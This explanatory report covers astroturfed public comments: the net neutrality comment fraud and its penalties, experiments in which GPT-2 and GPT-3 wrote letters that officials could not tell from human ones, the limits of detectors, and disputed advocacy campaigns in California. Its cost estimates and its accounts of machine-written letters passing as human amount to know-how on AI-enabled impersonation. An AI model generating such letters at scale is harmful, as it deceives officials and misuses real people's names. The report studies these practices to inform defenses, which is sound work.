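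### Why the broadband companies paid no penalty

James's office said it "has not found evidence" that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, and it therefore did not find that they had violated New York law. This reasoning implies that the companies could legally pay for the campaign, keep their names off it and let other organisations serve as its public face. The offence was submitting comments in the names of people who had not agreed, which the contractors had done.

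The companies were partly responsible for their own ignorance. The report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), described "several significant red flags". In early May 2017, shortly after the campaign's first comments went in, news stories quoted people who said that someone had used their names without permission. Broadband for America and its lobbying firm discussed and linked to these stories in emails, yet the campaign continued for months. Under the "knew or should have known" test from the New Orleans case, the emails would have been much more damaging. James said the conduct of the companies and the lobbying firm raised "serious concerns", but she had no penalty to impose for it.

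In May 2021, three of the contractors agreed to pay penalties and accept restrictions on how they run future advocacy campaigns. Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million. Opt-Intelligence and React2Media agreed to pay $550,000 and $150,000, though press accounts disagree about which company paid the larger sum. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that James secured another $615,000 in May 2023 from LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient. LCX's share was $400,000, according to Good Jobs First's database of corporate penalties, which leaves $215,000 for the other two.

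The Independent reports that LCX and Lead ID each fabricated responses for 1.5 million consumers and that Ifficient supplied more than 840,000. These and the 5.4 million comments covered by the 2021 settlements add up to about 9.2 million, well above the total usually given for the whole campaign, so some of the counts presumably overlap.

Together the penalties come to about $5 million, more than the $4.2 million that Broadband for America had spent on lead generators. Fluent paid the equivalent of 77 cents for each comment it had faked. Penalties of this size should discourage contractors from faking comments again, at least if they expect another investigation as long as this one, which took four years. They would do less to deter sponsors, since the companies that financed the campaign got their comments and paid no fine.

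Law & Crime reports that the three firms in the 2021 settlements had also worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, which produced over a million comments to federal agencies and 3.5 million signatures on letters and petitions. James did not claim that all of these were false, but she recommended that advocacy groups ensure they have valid consent, that lawmakers strengthen the law against deceptive comments, and that agencies hold groups and their vendors more accountable for what they submit. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* lists a further proposal for technical safeguards against unauthorised bulk submissions.

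### What 49 cents bought

Broadband for America's $4.2 million paid for over 8.5 million comments, at about 49 cents each. If the same money also paid for the more than 500,000 fake letters that the contractors sent to members of Congress, each message cost about 47 cents. That price included a margin for every intermediary and was also meant to cover the advertisements and solicitations that the contractors had promised but mostly never ran.

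Lead generation took a little over half of the campaign's $8.2 million budget. The industry's plan also included press outreach, social media campaigns and coordinated filings from companies and free-market economists, which presumably took much of the other $4 million. Dividing the whole budget by the number of comments gives 96 cents per comment, close to the rate Media Bridge advertised to clients of a million supporters for a million dollars. Both rates are far below the $750 that the coal industry's contractor had charged for each letter from a local organisation.

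A language model could now write the same number of letters for very little. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A letter of 200 tokens is about 150 words long, so 8.5 million letters would take 1.7 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens of output, the bill would be:

1,700 × $10 = $17,000

This is a fifth of a cent per letter, or 0.4 percent of what the lead generators received. The cost would remain a small fraction of that sum under less favorable assumptions. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* puts the average comment in such campaigns at 223 words. Letters of that length would need about 300 tokens each and raise the bill to about $25,000. A model ten times as expensive would bring it to about $250,000, or 6 percent of what the lead generators received.

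Broadband for America was paying for the names of real people who had agreed to be quoted, so AI could not have saved it $4 million. Text was already cheap in 2017, when Media Bridge's uploads consisted of a few prewritten statements and the output of a simple template program.

The names were also cheap, since Fluent already had millions of them and LCX could copy 1.4 million from the internet. Consent was the expensive part, and the contractors charged for it without obtaining it. Nobody knows what 8.5 million honest agreements would have cost. Few people used the web pages that openly asked for comments against the rules, so each agreement would probably have cost far more than 49 cents, if that many willing people existed at all.

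The teenage student's comments support the same conclusion. He didn't need real names or anyone's consent, and working alone with a computer, he produced almost as many comments as all the industry's contractors combined.

AI could therefore make an honest campaign of this size much cheaper only if it lowered the cost of finding and persuading willing people. Advocacy platforms were selling that service in 2025 and 2026. A dishonest campaign could save much less, because its largest expense in 2017 was for work that nobody did.

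### Whether the comments changed the decision

On 14 December 2017 the FCC voted three to two, along party lines, to repeal the rules. A Democratic majority had adopted them in 2015, also on a party-line vote, even though American Commitment had gathered nearly 800,000 comments against net neutrality before that vote and claimed a "landslide". Control of the commission changed between the two votes, and Trump's chairman, Ajit Pai, wanted repeal and had the votes for it.

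About 9.3 million fake comments supported keeping the net neutrality rules, and 8.5 million supported repeal. Since the totals were close and the larger one favored keeping the rules, the number of fake comments alone cannot have caused the repeal.

The industry's planning papers said that public support would give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal he already favoured. One broadband executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that the group wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". Entergy's paid supporters in New Orleans seem to have served the same purpose.

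An analysis from the summer of 2017 shows how the comments could have provided that cover. Techdirt's *98.5% Of Original Comments To The FCC Oppose Killing Net Neutrality* (2017) quotes the analysis, which found that 7.75 million comments came from disposable email addresses and that nearly all of them supported the rules. Of the other comments, 61 percent favoured repeal and 38 percent opposed it. Someone who removed the crude forgeries but missed the better ones could therefore report in good faith that most commenters agreed with the industry. Kao, who set aside duplicates and prewritten letters on both sides, estimated that 99.7 percent of the remaining comments favoured keeping the rules.

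Gizmodo judged that the comments became a scandal instead of providing political cover. That fairly describes the publicity, but the repeal passed on schedule and almost certainly would have passed without the comments.

Research on other agencies also gives little reason to think that the volume of comments changes rules. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns during Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings between 2012 and 2016. The study coded what each campaign and other commenters asked for, along with the content of the proposed and final rules. It assessed separately whether the agency responded to a campaign in its procedures and whether the substance of the rule moved in the campaign's direction. According to its abstract, campaigns drew a limited procedural response and no substantive one.

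This is the most direct evidence available on the question, but it is a limited guide to the FCC case. It covers a single agency, and most of the campaigns had a different kind of sponsor. In Prasad's table of 691 campaigns from this research, environmental groups ran 411 and industry ran 198. An association between requests and rules is also hard to interpret, because an agency may do what a campaign asks for its own reasons. Balla and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much even substantive comments affect decisions, and that the effect of mass campaigns is harder to establish. They add that some sponsors may mainly want new members and donations, and their campaigns can succeed without changing the rule.

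Comments on particular points seem to have some effect. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of regulations with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. The rate was above half when commenters only wanted clearer wording and significantly lower when they wanted substantive changes. Because these figures count issues rather than letters, they are more relevant to the broadband industry's coordinated filings than to its mass comments.

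None of this research tests Broadband for America's intended use, which was to protect a proposal the agency had already made. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, considers separately whether a campaign informs an agency's leaders directly and whether it works through the elected officials who oversee them. The half-million fake letters to Congress fit the second route, since Congress could have intervened to save the rules. No public evidence shows that any member changed position because of the letters.

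The contractors' methods did affect at least one legislator. In February 2018 Gary Simrill, the majority leader of South Carolina's House of Representatives, received a form letter about the sale of an energy company in the name of a close friend, William Barron. Simrill found this odd and called Barron, who said someone was impersonating him. None of Simrill's Republican colleagues could find a constituent who had sent one of the letters. The Consumer Energy Alliance, the industry group behind the campaign, asked for an investigation and later acknowledged discrepancies in its vendors' data. A source told BuzzFeed News that those vendors were Media Bridge and LCX. Simrill said the episode had "poisoned the well", because he now wonders whether an email from a constituent is fake or comes from someone who needs help.

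## Two experiments with machine-written letters to officials

Two American experiments tested whether officials would notice that letters had been written by a language model. The letters lacked the shared template that exposed many of the fake net neutrality comments. Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, sent about a thousand to a federal agency in 2019. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent thousands to state legislators in 2020. Both projects used models that are primitive by the standards of 2026, so their results are best taken as a minimum for how well machine-written letters can pass as human-written.

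### A thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. A state that wants to depart from the federal rules must apply for a waiver, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, takes public comments before it decides. In 2019 Idaho applied for a waiver to make recipients report on their work or community activities. Comments on such plans could matter in court, because judges had already blocked similar plans in three states where officials had not considered comments showing that the plans undermined Medicaid's purpose.

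According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), Weiss had learned how much advocacy groups value the comment period, and he wanted agencies to understand how easily someone could abuse it. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (Weiss, 2019) describes how he used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year. This version has 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Weiss *fine-tuned* it (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) using 18,896 comments that people had sent about similar plans in 17 other states, and he replaced those states' names with Idaho's.

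The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant. Over four days at the end of October, a program on an old laptop submitted them through the CMS website. The site stopped accepting comments from his computer after 897, but it accepted the other 104 from different internet addresses, some of them in Germany. Weiss estimated that repeating the experiment would cost under $100.

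CMS received 1,810 comments, so the machine had written 55.3 percent of them. The share was that high because few people write to the government about a state's Medicaid waiver. Among the comments on net neutrality, the same thousand would have been about one in every 22,000.

Many of the comments made points that CMS would have had to take seriously, such as the number of people who would lose coverage and the cost of checking their paperwork. Weiss noted that some resembled the arguments that had defeated the earlier plans in court. But the model had learned these arguments from earlier commenters, so CMS would probably have received them anyway. The invented experience was potentially more harmful, because an official can assess an argument without knowing who made it, but a personal story is evidence only if the person exists. The model wrote one comment as a social worker with 35 years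 in Idaho and another as a diabetic parent worried about paying for medicine.

The comment period closed on Saturday 2 November. The following Monday, Weiss told CMS what he had done and formally withdrew all 1,001 comments. He had put a short tag in each one so the agency could find them, and he supplied a list. CMS supported removing them from consideration.

Weiss then paid online workers to judge whether comments came from a person or a bot. He first tested them on six easy cases, including three incoherent comments from the same model, and used only the answers of the 108 people who got at least five right. Each of them then judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 machine-written and 50 human ones. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

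The judges labelled 69 percent of the machine's comments and 67 percent of the human comments as human, so the true author made almost no difference to their guesses. Nobody spotted the bot that posed as a "physician and health educator". Some real comments looked fake because the senders had apparently left in a campaign form's instruction to insert their comment.

Weiss had thrown out about half of the GPT-2 output he read, so the test measured his selection as well as the model's writing. The judges weren't Medicaid officials, and they spent about 13 seconds on each comment. An expert with more time might have done better, though an agency facing thousands of comments may not have much more time for each.

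### 32,398 emails to state legislators

Kreps and Kriner measured how often legislators replied to machine-written and human-written letters. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they had student assistants write letters to legislators taking left-wing and right-wing positions on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They gave these letters as examples to GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced model in 2020, and had it write new ones. A program then sent legislators a mixture of student and machine letters and recorded how many of each got a reply. The results appeared in *New Media & Society* in March 2023.

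The researchers sent 32,398 emails. The Intermountain's *Probably needs to be a law* (2023), a newspaper column about the experiment, gives the number of legislators as 7,132, which Kreps and Kriner round to 7,200. Each legislator received four or five emails, roughly half of them written by GPT-3. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023), the researchers named the fictitious senders by combining common first names from Social Security data with common surnames from the census.

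Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the student letters and 15.4 percent of the machine letters. The two rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. The machine letters had a higher response rate on education, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Their response rate was about 4 percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

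The reply rate for the machine-written emails was 1.9 points lower, which amounts to 11 percent fewer replies. With some 16,000 emails of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a gap wider than about 0.8 points, at least if each email counts as a separate trial. Gothamist's conclusion that politicians couldn't tell the difference is therefore a little too strong. Something about the machine letters put off a minority of offices, particularly on three of the issues. The larger finding still holds, because a forger who can send unlimited letters for almost nothing will hardly be deterred by that loss.

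### What a reply measures

Researchers have long sent emails under invented names to find out whether legislators ignore Black, Hispanic or Muslim constituents. Replies measure this directly, since being ignored is itself the harm. Kreps and Kriner used replies as an indirect sign that offices found the letters credible, assuming that a busy legislator would not answer an obviously robotic message.

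One of their own examples shows the weakness of this. GPT-3 wrote a letter that began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." The legislator, somewhat confused, wrote back to ask whether Rebecca was really the sender's name, but also agreed with the sender about gun rights and asked to meet in person. The letter got a reply even though the legislator had noticed the kind of mistake that gives away machine writing. Offices may well answer letters they half suspect, because a polite response takes little effort and ignoring a real voter could do more harm.

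Silence is just as hard to interpret, because legislators ignored more than four in five of the student letters too, and an office may count a letter for or against a bill without answering it. A warm reply also doesn't show that a letter influenced a vote. When "Margaret", supposedly 15 years old, wrote in support of reproductive rights, a legislator thanked her for urging support for a bill, but may have supported it already.

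The experiment also included no letters from real constituents. Students wrote the "human" letters to order, sometimes in voices other than their own, and these letters went out under invented names, as GPT-3's did. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3's writing was almost as acceptable as a student's, but not of how either would compare with a letter from someone who lives in the district and can answer the phone.

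### Deceiving officials for research

Neither CMS nor the legislators had agreed to take part. At the reply rates above, legislative offices sent roughly 5,300 replies to people who did not exist, which took some time they could have given to real constituents. The Intermountain's columnist, who heard about the experiment from a member of West Virginia's House of Delegates, objected strongly enough to suggest a law, but wrongly wrote that a machine had written all the letters.

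The usual defence for not telling officials about a test is that they would have read their mail differently. Kreps and Kriner's university put the project through an extra ethical review, and the researchers told some legislators afterwards. They also varied the letters' political slant at random, so they weren't campaigning for anything. Weiss undid more of his experiment by withdrawing every comment before CMS made a decision, and he kept his submission program private.

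Experimenters could avoid most of the deception by asking real constituents to send letters that a model had drafted. This would test the writing fairly, but it would not show whether an office can recognise an invented person.

### Would current models make the same mistakes?

Kreps and Kriner suggested that offices look for bland or repetitive text, contradictions like Rebecca's, and above all a lack of detail about the district. They thought a forger could remove these faults only by having a person check the letters, which would defeat the point of automating the work.

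That advice was reasonable for GPT-3 but is now out of date. Weiss had to fine-tune his model on nearly 19,000 comments, and Kreps and Kriner had to give theirs sample letters. A current model needs only a request, and can proofread its own work. In 2026 the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, published a post, written entirely by Claude Opus 4.6, that analyzed comments to the FCC. A model like that will name the local high school or a dangerous junction if the operator gives it the district and web access. If a machine-written letter lacks local detail now, the operator most likely didn't ask for any, and many letters from real people lack it too.

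Current models may have a different weakness. *DOCKET* (2026) linked 42.3 million federal comments to the rules they addressed, then asked language models how particular rules should change and compared their answers with the actual comments. The models' comments sounded like the public's, but mostly repeated points from government and industry. They rarely included points from labour unions, advocates or individuals, even when the models were told to write from one of those perspectives.

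A forger who left the arguments to the model might therefore produce letters from supposed citizens that all argue like a trade association. Someone reading the whole docket could notice this more easily than someone reading one letter. A sponsor with its own message would have less trouble with this, because it can tell the model what to argue.

### Looking for machine text in real dockets

Kreps and Kriner also had some hope for detection software, which they reported in 2023 could reach an accuracy of almost 90 percent. That accuracy is of limited use to an official judging a single comment.

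Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 500 are machine-written, and has a detector that is right 90 percent of the time about each kind. It will correctly flag 450 machine-written comments. It will also flag 950 of the 9,500 human ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged comments will be from people. If the agency discarded every flagged comment, it might miss a point that the law required it to answer.

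The same detector is more useful for estimating how much machine text the docket contains. It has flagged 1,400 comments, or 14 percent, and the agency knows that it wrongly flags 10 percent of human comments and catches 90 percent of the others. The true share is then:

(14% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 5%

This works only if the error rates are right, and they can change whenever a new model appears. Pew Research Center's 2026 work on AI-written text likewise notes that detectors sometimes misjudge individual documents, but that patterns become visible across very large collections.

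Evidence from real dockets is mixed. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged very few comments in two recent FCC proceedings as AI-written. One of the proceedings, about moving the telephone network to internet technology, had only 61 comments. A subject like that attracts specialists and is an unlikely target for a mass campaign. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report of high volumes of comments on energy projects and green regulations, often written with the help of automation and AI. According to Bloomberg, some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated.

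Such a system could easily screen out legitimate commenters. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had volunteers draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing significantly easier for people at every level of education, though it did not help them understand the policy. Even a detector that worked perfectly would flag a nurse who used a model to tidy up a comment expressing her own views, along with the forgeries.

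Weiss therefore recommended checking the sender, and his advice has stayed useful longer than any list of verbal clues. He favoured tests to confirm that a commenter is human, and verification codes sent to an email address or phone. He admitted that determined forgers could get around both, for instance by setting up large numbers of addresses, but they would leave a trail for investigators. The checks also burden honest commenters. Some people with disabilities struggle with the tests, and nobody could comment anonymously if every comment needed a working phone number.

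### Whether real letters change votes

All of this matters more if letters affect what legislators do. Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, has twice tested whether they do, with real constituents.

His first experiment, published in 2009, concerned bills for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. A coalition was asking supporters to email their state legislators, and Bergan compared legislators randomly chosen to receive the emails with those who were not. The emails raised support in critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, according to *Contacting your legislator?* (Bergan, 2023). For example, if half the legislators would have voted for the bills without the emails, about 70 percent would have done so after receiving them.

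The campaign sent only about three emails per legislator, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reviews this research. The post adds that each New Hampshire legislator represents just 3,000 or so people, so three emails may have been more than most bills attracted.

The second experiment took place in Michigan in 2011, when a health group was campaigning for a bill requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. For *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2014) randomly divided the state's legislators into a control group and three groups that were to receive 22, 33 or 65 phone calls each. A consulting firm rang constituents on behalf of the health group, told them about the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately, so the legislators heard from real voters who had agreed to call. Legislators assigned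 to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those in the control group.

The number of calls seemed to make no difference. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear from so few people on most issues that even a handful of calls may be enough. The experiment was probably too small to settle this, but if he is right, being able to produce a million letters is of little use against a state legislator, because a volunteer could write the few that matter by hand. AI would be more useful for writing to every legislator about every minor bill at once.

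Kreps and Kriner sent more emails per legislator than the New Hampshire campaign did, but they split them across six issues and both political sides, so few offices can have received several letters on the same side of the same issue. A sponsor trying to influence one bill would send all its letters on one side of that bill.

Bergan's 20-point effect still doesn't show what a machine-written campaign would likely achieve. The constituents in his study were real, and legislators could call them back. Both bills were also fairly obscure, and Bergan says party positions were not clear, although some Michigan Republicans opposed the bullying bill. He expects smaller effects on well-known and divisive issues, such as the six that Kreps and Kriner chose.

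Changing votes is also easier than changing outcomes, since most bills pass or fail by more than a few votes. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing one outcome takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. These estimates rest on many assumptions and on two experiments with one campaign each. Even the Michigan estimate ranges from 6,200 to 130,000 messages.

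### Why the effect may shrink

Legislators in Bergan's experiments had little reason to doubt that a letter came from a voter, and the effort of writing it was a sign that the voter cared about the issue. If a machine can write the letter, receiving one is much weaker evidence of either.

As an invented example, suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her district cares about a bill. She believes there is a 60 percent chance of getting at least three letters if it does, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. If at least three arrive, she should raise her estimate to 86 percent. Now suppose there is also a 50 percent chance that a sponsor has faked three letters, whatever the district thinks. The chance of getting at least three letters is then 80 percent if the district cares and 55 percent if it doesn't, so their arrival should raise her estimate only to 59 percent.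 Real letters would lose as much influence as fake ones, because she can't tell them apart.

An official may discount letters more heavily when she disagrees with them. Bergan and two colleagues asked elected local officials across the United States to assess an imaginary email about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the email judged its writer more harshly on every question, including whether the writer was sincere and whether the email was a form letter. The possibility that AI wrote a letter gives officials another excuse to dismiss opponents while still believing supporters.

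The same study found that writers could partly protect themselves by summarising and citing relevant research, which persuaded officials that they understood the subject. In 2023 a citation still showed some effort. A language model can now add one to every letter, so officials will presumably learn to give citations less credit too.

Constituents may also change their behaviour, since someone who expects an office to take her letter for a fake has less reason to write it. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study how knowing about machine-written messages affects people's attitudes to contacting politicians.

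Kreps and Kriner advise legislators to rely less on the volume of mail and more on district polls and town meetings. Many state legislators can't afford polls. Meetings are harder to fake than letters, but they favour people with a free evening, and a sponsor can still pay people to attend, as Entergy's contractors did in New Orleans.

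## AI advocacy platforms in California, 2025 and 2026

Advocacy platforms work for clients who want a particular decision, unlike Weiss, who withdrew his comments before anyone acted on them, and Kreps and Kriner, who argued both sides of every issue. Several platforms now advertise AI. In 2025 and 2026, people in California and North Carolina disowned messages that two of these platforms, CiviClick and Speak4, had sent to officials in their names. The people behind the Californian messages deny that AI wrote them, so it is unclear whether these were AI campaigns. A third company, Influent, acknowledges using AI. A woman complained about its software after she typed a sentence supporting a lawsuit and got back a letter opposing it.

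### The South Coast heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. According to South Coast AQMD (2025), ten of the 13 board members who vote on its rules are elected officials, such as county supervisors. Because they have to win elections, these members have the same reasons as legislators to care about the mail they receive.

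In 2025 the board considered amendments to Rule 1111, on gas furnaces, and Rule 1121, on gas water heaters. Both appliances emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* reports that the original proposal would have required all new furnaces and water heaters to be zero-emission by a certain date. The revised version instead set manufacturers targets for the zero-emission share of their sales, starting at 30 percent and reaching 90 percent by 2036. It would have cut emissions by 6 tons a day, compared with 10 under the original.

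Manufacturers would also have paid a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance they sold, and would probably have passed it on to customers. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that even the weaker version would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

The gas industry fought the proposal mainly through local government. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* found that a coalition including SoCalGas, the country's largest gas utility, had persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose it. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company, to carry out his separate operation aimed at residents.

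Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described the work in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections. Klink said he had needed "real emails from real voters very quickly", and that CiviClick had told him what results it would guarantee. The company contacted more than half a million people from its own database. Partway through, the district amended the rules, and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. CiviClick then ran a second round, which Klink said produced three times as many emails as the first.

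Clevinger put the total at more than 20,000, which implies about 5,000 emails in the first round and 15,000 in the second. That is roughly one email for every 25 people contacted, or 4 percent, though there were fewer senders if some people wrote twice. That rate is not absurd on its face, unlike the 99.9 percent overlap that exposed LCX's recycled names in the net neutrality case. But guaranteeing a number of emails creates the same pressure as Hawthorn's order for five letters per district.

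Some of those who did agree may have misunderstood the proposal. Klink told Campaigns and Elections that the rules would have forced new construction to go all-electric and that one of them covered air conditioners. If CiviClick's messages described the rules the same way, some residents were objecting to provisions that were not in the version before the board.

### The vote in June 2025

About 250 people joined the board's meeting on 6 June, in person or online. The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five and sent it back to a committee, with no date for its return.

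Klink said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". The strongest independent support for this is the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), which reported, citing agency insiders, that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. The insiders said an agenda item usually attracts a handful of comments at most. This shows that board members would have noticed the emails, but it is weaker evidence that the emails changed anyone's vote.

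The members who voted against the rules had plenty of other reasons. Janet Nguyen, an Orange County supervisor, said the rules would penalise people by raising the cost of household appliances. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the region's US Attorney had warned the board he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. By Klink's own count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a politician on the board might well give them more weight than emails from strangers.

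Clevinger said that his side had "won by one vote", but the result was 7–5. If one member had switched sides, the vote would have tied 6–6 and the rules would still have lacked a majority. Both men were promoting their services in a sponsored article, so they had an incentive to claim credit for the result. The emails may have mattered, but nobody has shown that the rules would have passed without them.

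### What CiviClick denies and what nobody has explained

The Los Angeles Times investigation, published in February 2026, originally presented the emails as the product of an AI-powered system. CiviClick, which calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", had not answered the newspaper's questions before publication. Clevinger later told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though clients were using the tool in others, and the newspaper added his denial to its story. Government Technology's reprint of the earlier version still has "AI-Generated Comments" in its headline.

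CiviClick also denies sending any email without the person's consent, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article. In the same article, the company says its AI tool asks a person questions about the issue, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and uses the answers to tailor an email. CiviClick also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign.

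No public evidence contradicts the denial about AI, but how the emails were produced is unclear. In the sponsored article, Clevinger had contrasted his firm with rivals that send form letters, and promoted its "personalized 1-to-1 messages" and individual storytelling. Thousands of people may have written their own stories, or CiviClick may have combined prewritten passages, as a contractor did with a simple program in 2017. Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that confidentiality agreements prevented him from explaining how the company had generated the emails, or how it had identified and contacted the senders. He had still not explained this when the newspaper returned to the subject in August 2026.

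Nobody has said who paid for the campaign, so its sponsor remains unknown even if both of CiviClick's denials are true. Clevinger remarked that Klink had "raised the money", which suggests outside donors, but Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about funding. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose more than 100 clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas. That is a reason to ask Sempra whether it paid, but not evidence that it did.

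### What three denials out of five can prove

The district's staff were suspicious of the emails. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, which suggests that whoever or whatever wrote it did not know who he was. Several emails came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. This may have an innocent explanation, since a platform that delivers mail for its users could send it all from one account.

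To check, staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent letters and three had no knowledge of them, according to Rainbow Yeung, a district spokesperson quoted in Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The district concluded that it could not judge the whole batch from so few answers.

If even one of the three is right, someone falsely attributed a message to a real person. Clevinger suggested to the Los Angeles Times that they might have forgotten, given how much time had passed. Three denials in five replies are not enough to rule this out. If a quarter of the people who had agreed to send messages had forgotten, five random replies would include three or more mistaken denials about 10 percent of the time. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four other people, who all said they had not sent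 anything. The Sierra Club had supported the rules, and he chose whom to contact, but all seven people would have to be mistaken for every message to be genuine. CiviClick could help settle this by releasing its record of when and how each of them agreed.

Three out of five is 60 percent, and it is tempting to conclude that 60 percent of the 20,000 emails were false. The sample cannot support this, even if the five people who replied were a random selection. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from the lowest true rate that could plausibly produce at least three denials to the highest that could plausibly produce no more than three. Writing *p* for the share of all the named senders who would deny their letters, the two limits solve these equations:

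10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.147

1 − 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) − *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.947

The interval therefore runs from about 15 to 95 percent, which for 20,000 emails would mean between about 3,000 and about 19,000 false ones.

Even that range is too narrow, because the five were not a random sample. They were the 3 percent who answered, and whether a person answered may depend on whether the letter was genuine. Someone who learns that a stranger has used her name may be angry enough to reply. But someone who has never heard of the air district may take its email for spam, and an email to an invented or outdated address will get no reply. The table shows how different numbers of false letters among the 172 could have produced the same five answers.

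| False letters among the 172 | Share who replied, if the letter was false | Share who replied, if it was genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (17 percent) | 3 of 30, or 10 percent | 2 of 142, or 1.4 percent |
| 103 (60 percent) | 3 of 103, or 2.9 percent | 2 of 69, or 2.9 percent |
| 140 (81 percent) | 3 of 140, or 2.1 percent | 2 of 32, or 6.3 percent |

The estimate of 60 percent is right only if both groups were equally likely to reply. Without any assumption about the 167 people who did not reply, the replies show only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 letters were false. The district has not said how it chose the 172. If staff picked the letters that looked most suspicious, the result would be even weaker evidence about the other letters.

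Emailing more people would only partly fix this. At the same response rate, the district would have to contact some 3,300 people to get about 96 replies, which would give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and 97 percent would still not reply. Phoning 200 randomly chosen people repeatedly until most of them answered would be more informative. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the district was considering a "more aggressive" way to check the comments and a secure portal for receiving them.

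### Calls for prosecution

Environmental groups asked the state Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles District Attorney, Nathan Hochman, to investigate the campaign. *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*, a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica, says the groups wanted to know who had funded it, whose names it had used without consent, and whether anyone had broken fraud or consumer protection laws. The groups also published a search tool for residents, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*

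Mary Nichols, who chaired California's state air board for 17 years, argued for prosecution in the Los Angeles Times. She correctly wrote that a majority of those who responded, three people, had denied sending the comments. She also wrote that the "flood of fake comments" had seemingly worked, which goes beyond the evidence on both the number of fakes and their effect. Nichols acknowledged that the law might not be clear enough to support a prosecution, in which case she wanted legislators to tighten it.

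According to Takemura, nobody had opened a formal investigation by mid-March 2026. As of early October, no prosecutor appears to have announced a finding against CiviClick or Klink, or cleared them. A prosecutor with subpoena power could probably use CiviClick's records and Klink's invoices to answer most of the open questions.

### The Bay Area and North Carolina

The Bay Area Air District, which covers the San Francisco region, had gone further than its southern counterpart. According to Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules*, it adopted rules in 2023 that would require households to replace worn-out gas water heaters and furnaces with electric ones. The rules were about to take effect, so opponents wanted to delay or weaken them.

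The Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, to email the air district's board members. The coalition was a project of the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and the Western States Petroleum Association. The San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* reports that ten residents denied sending the emails that bore their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "I never wrote the letter" (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2026). The Bay Area Council denied that the campaign had used AI.

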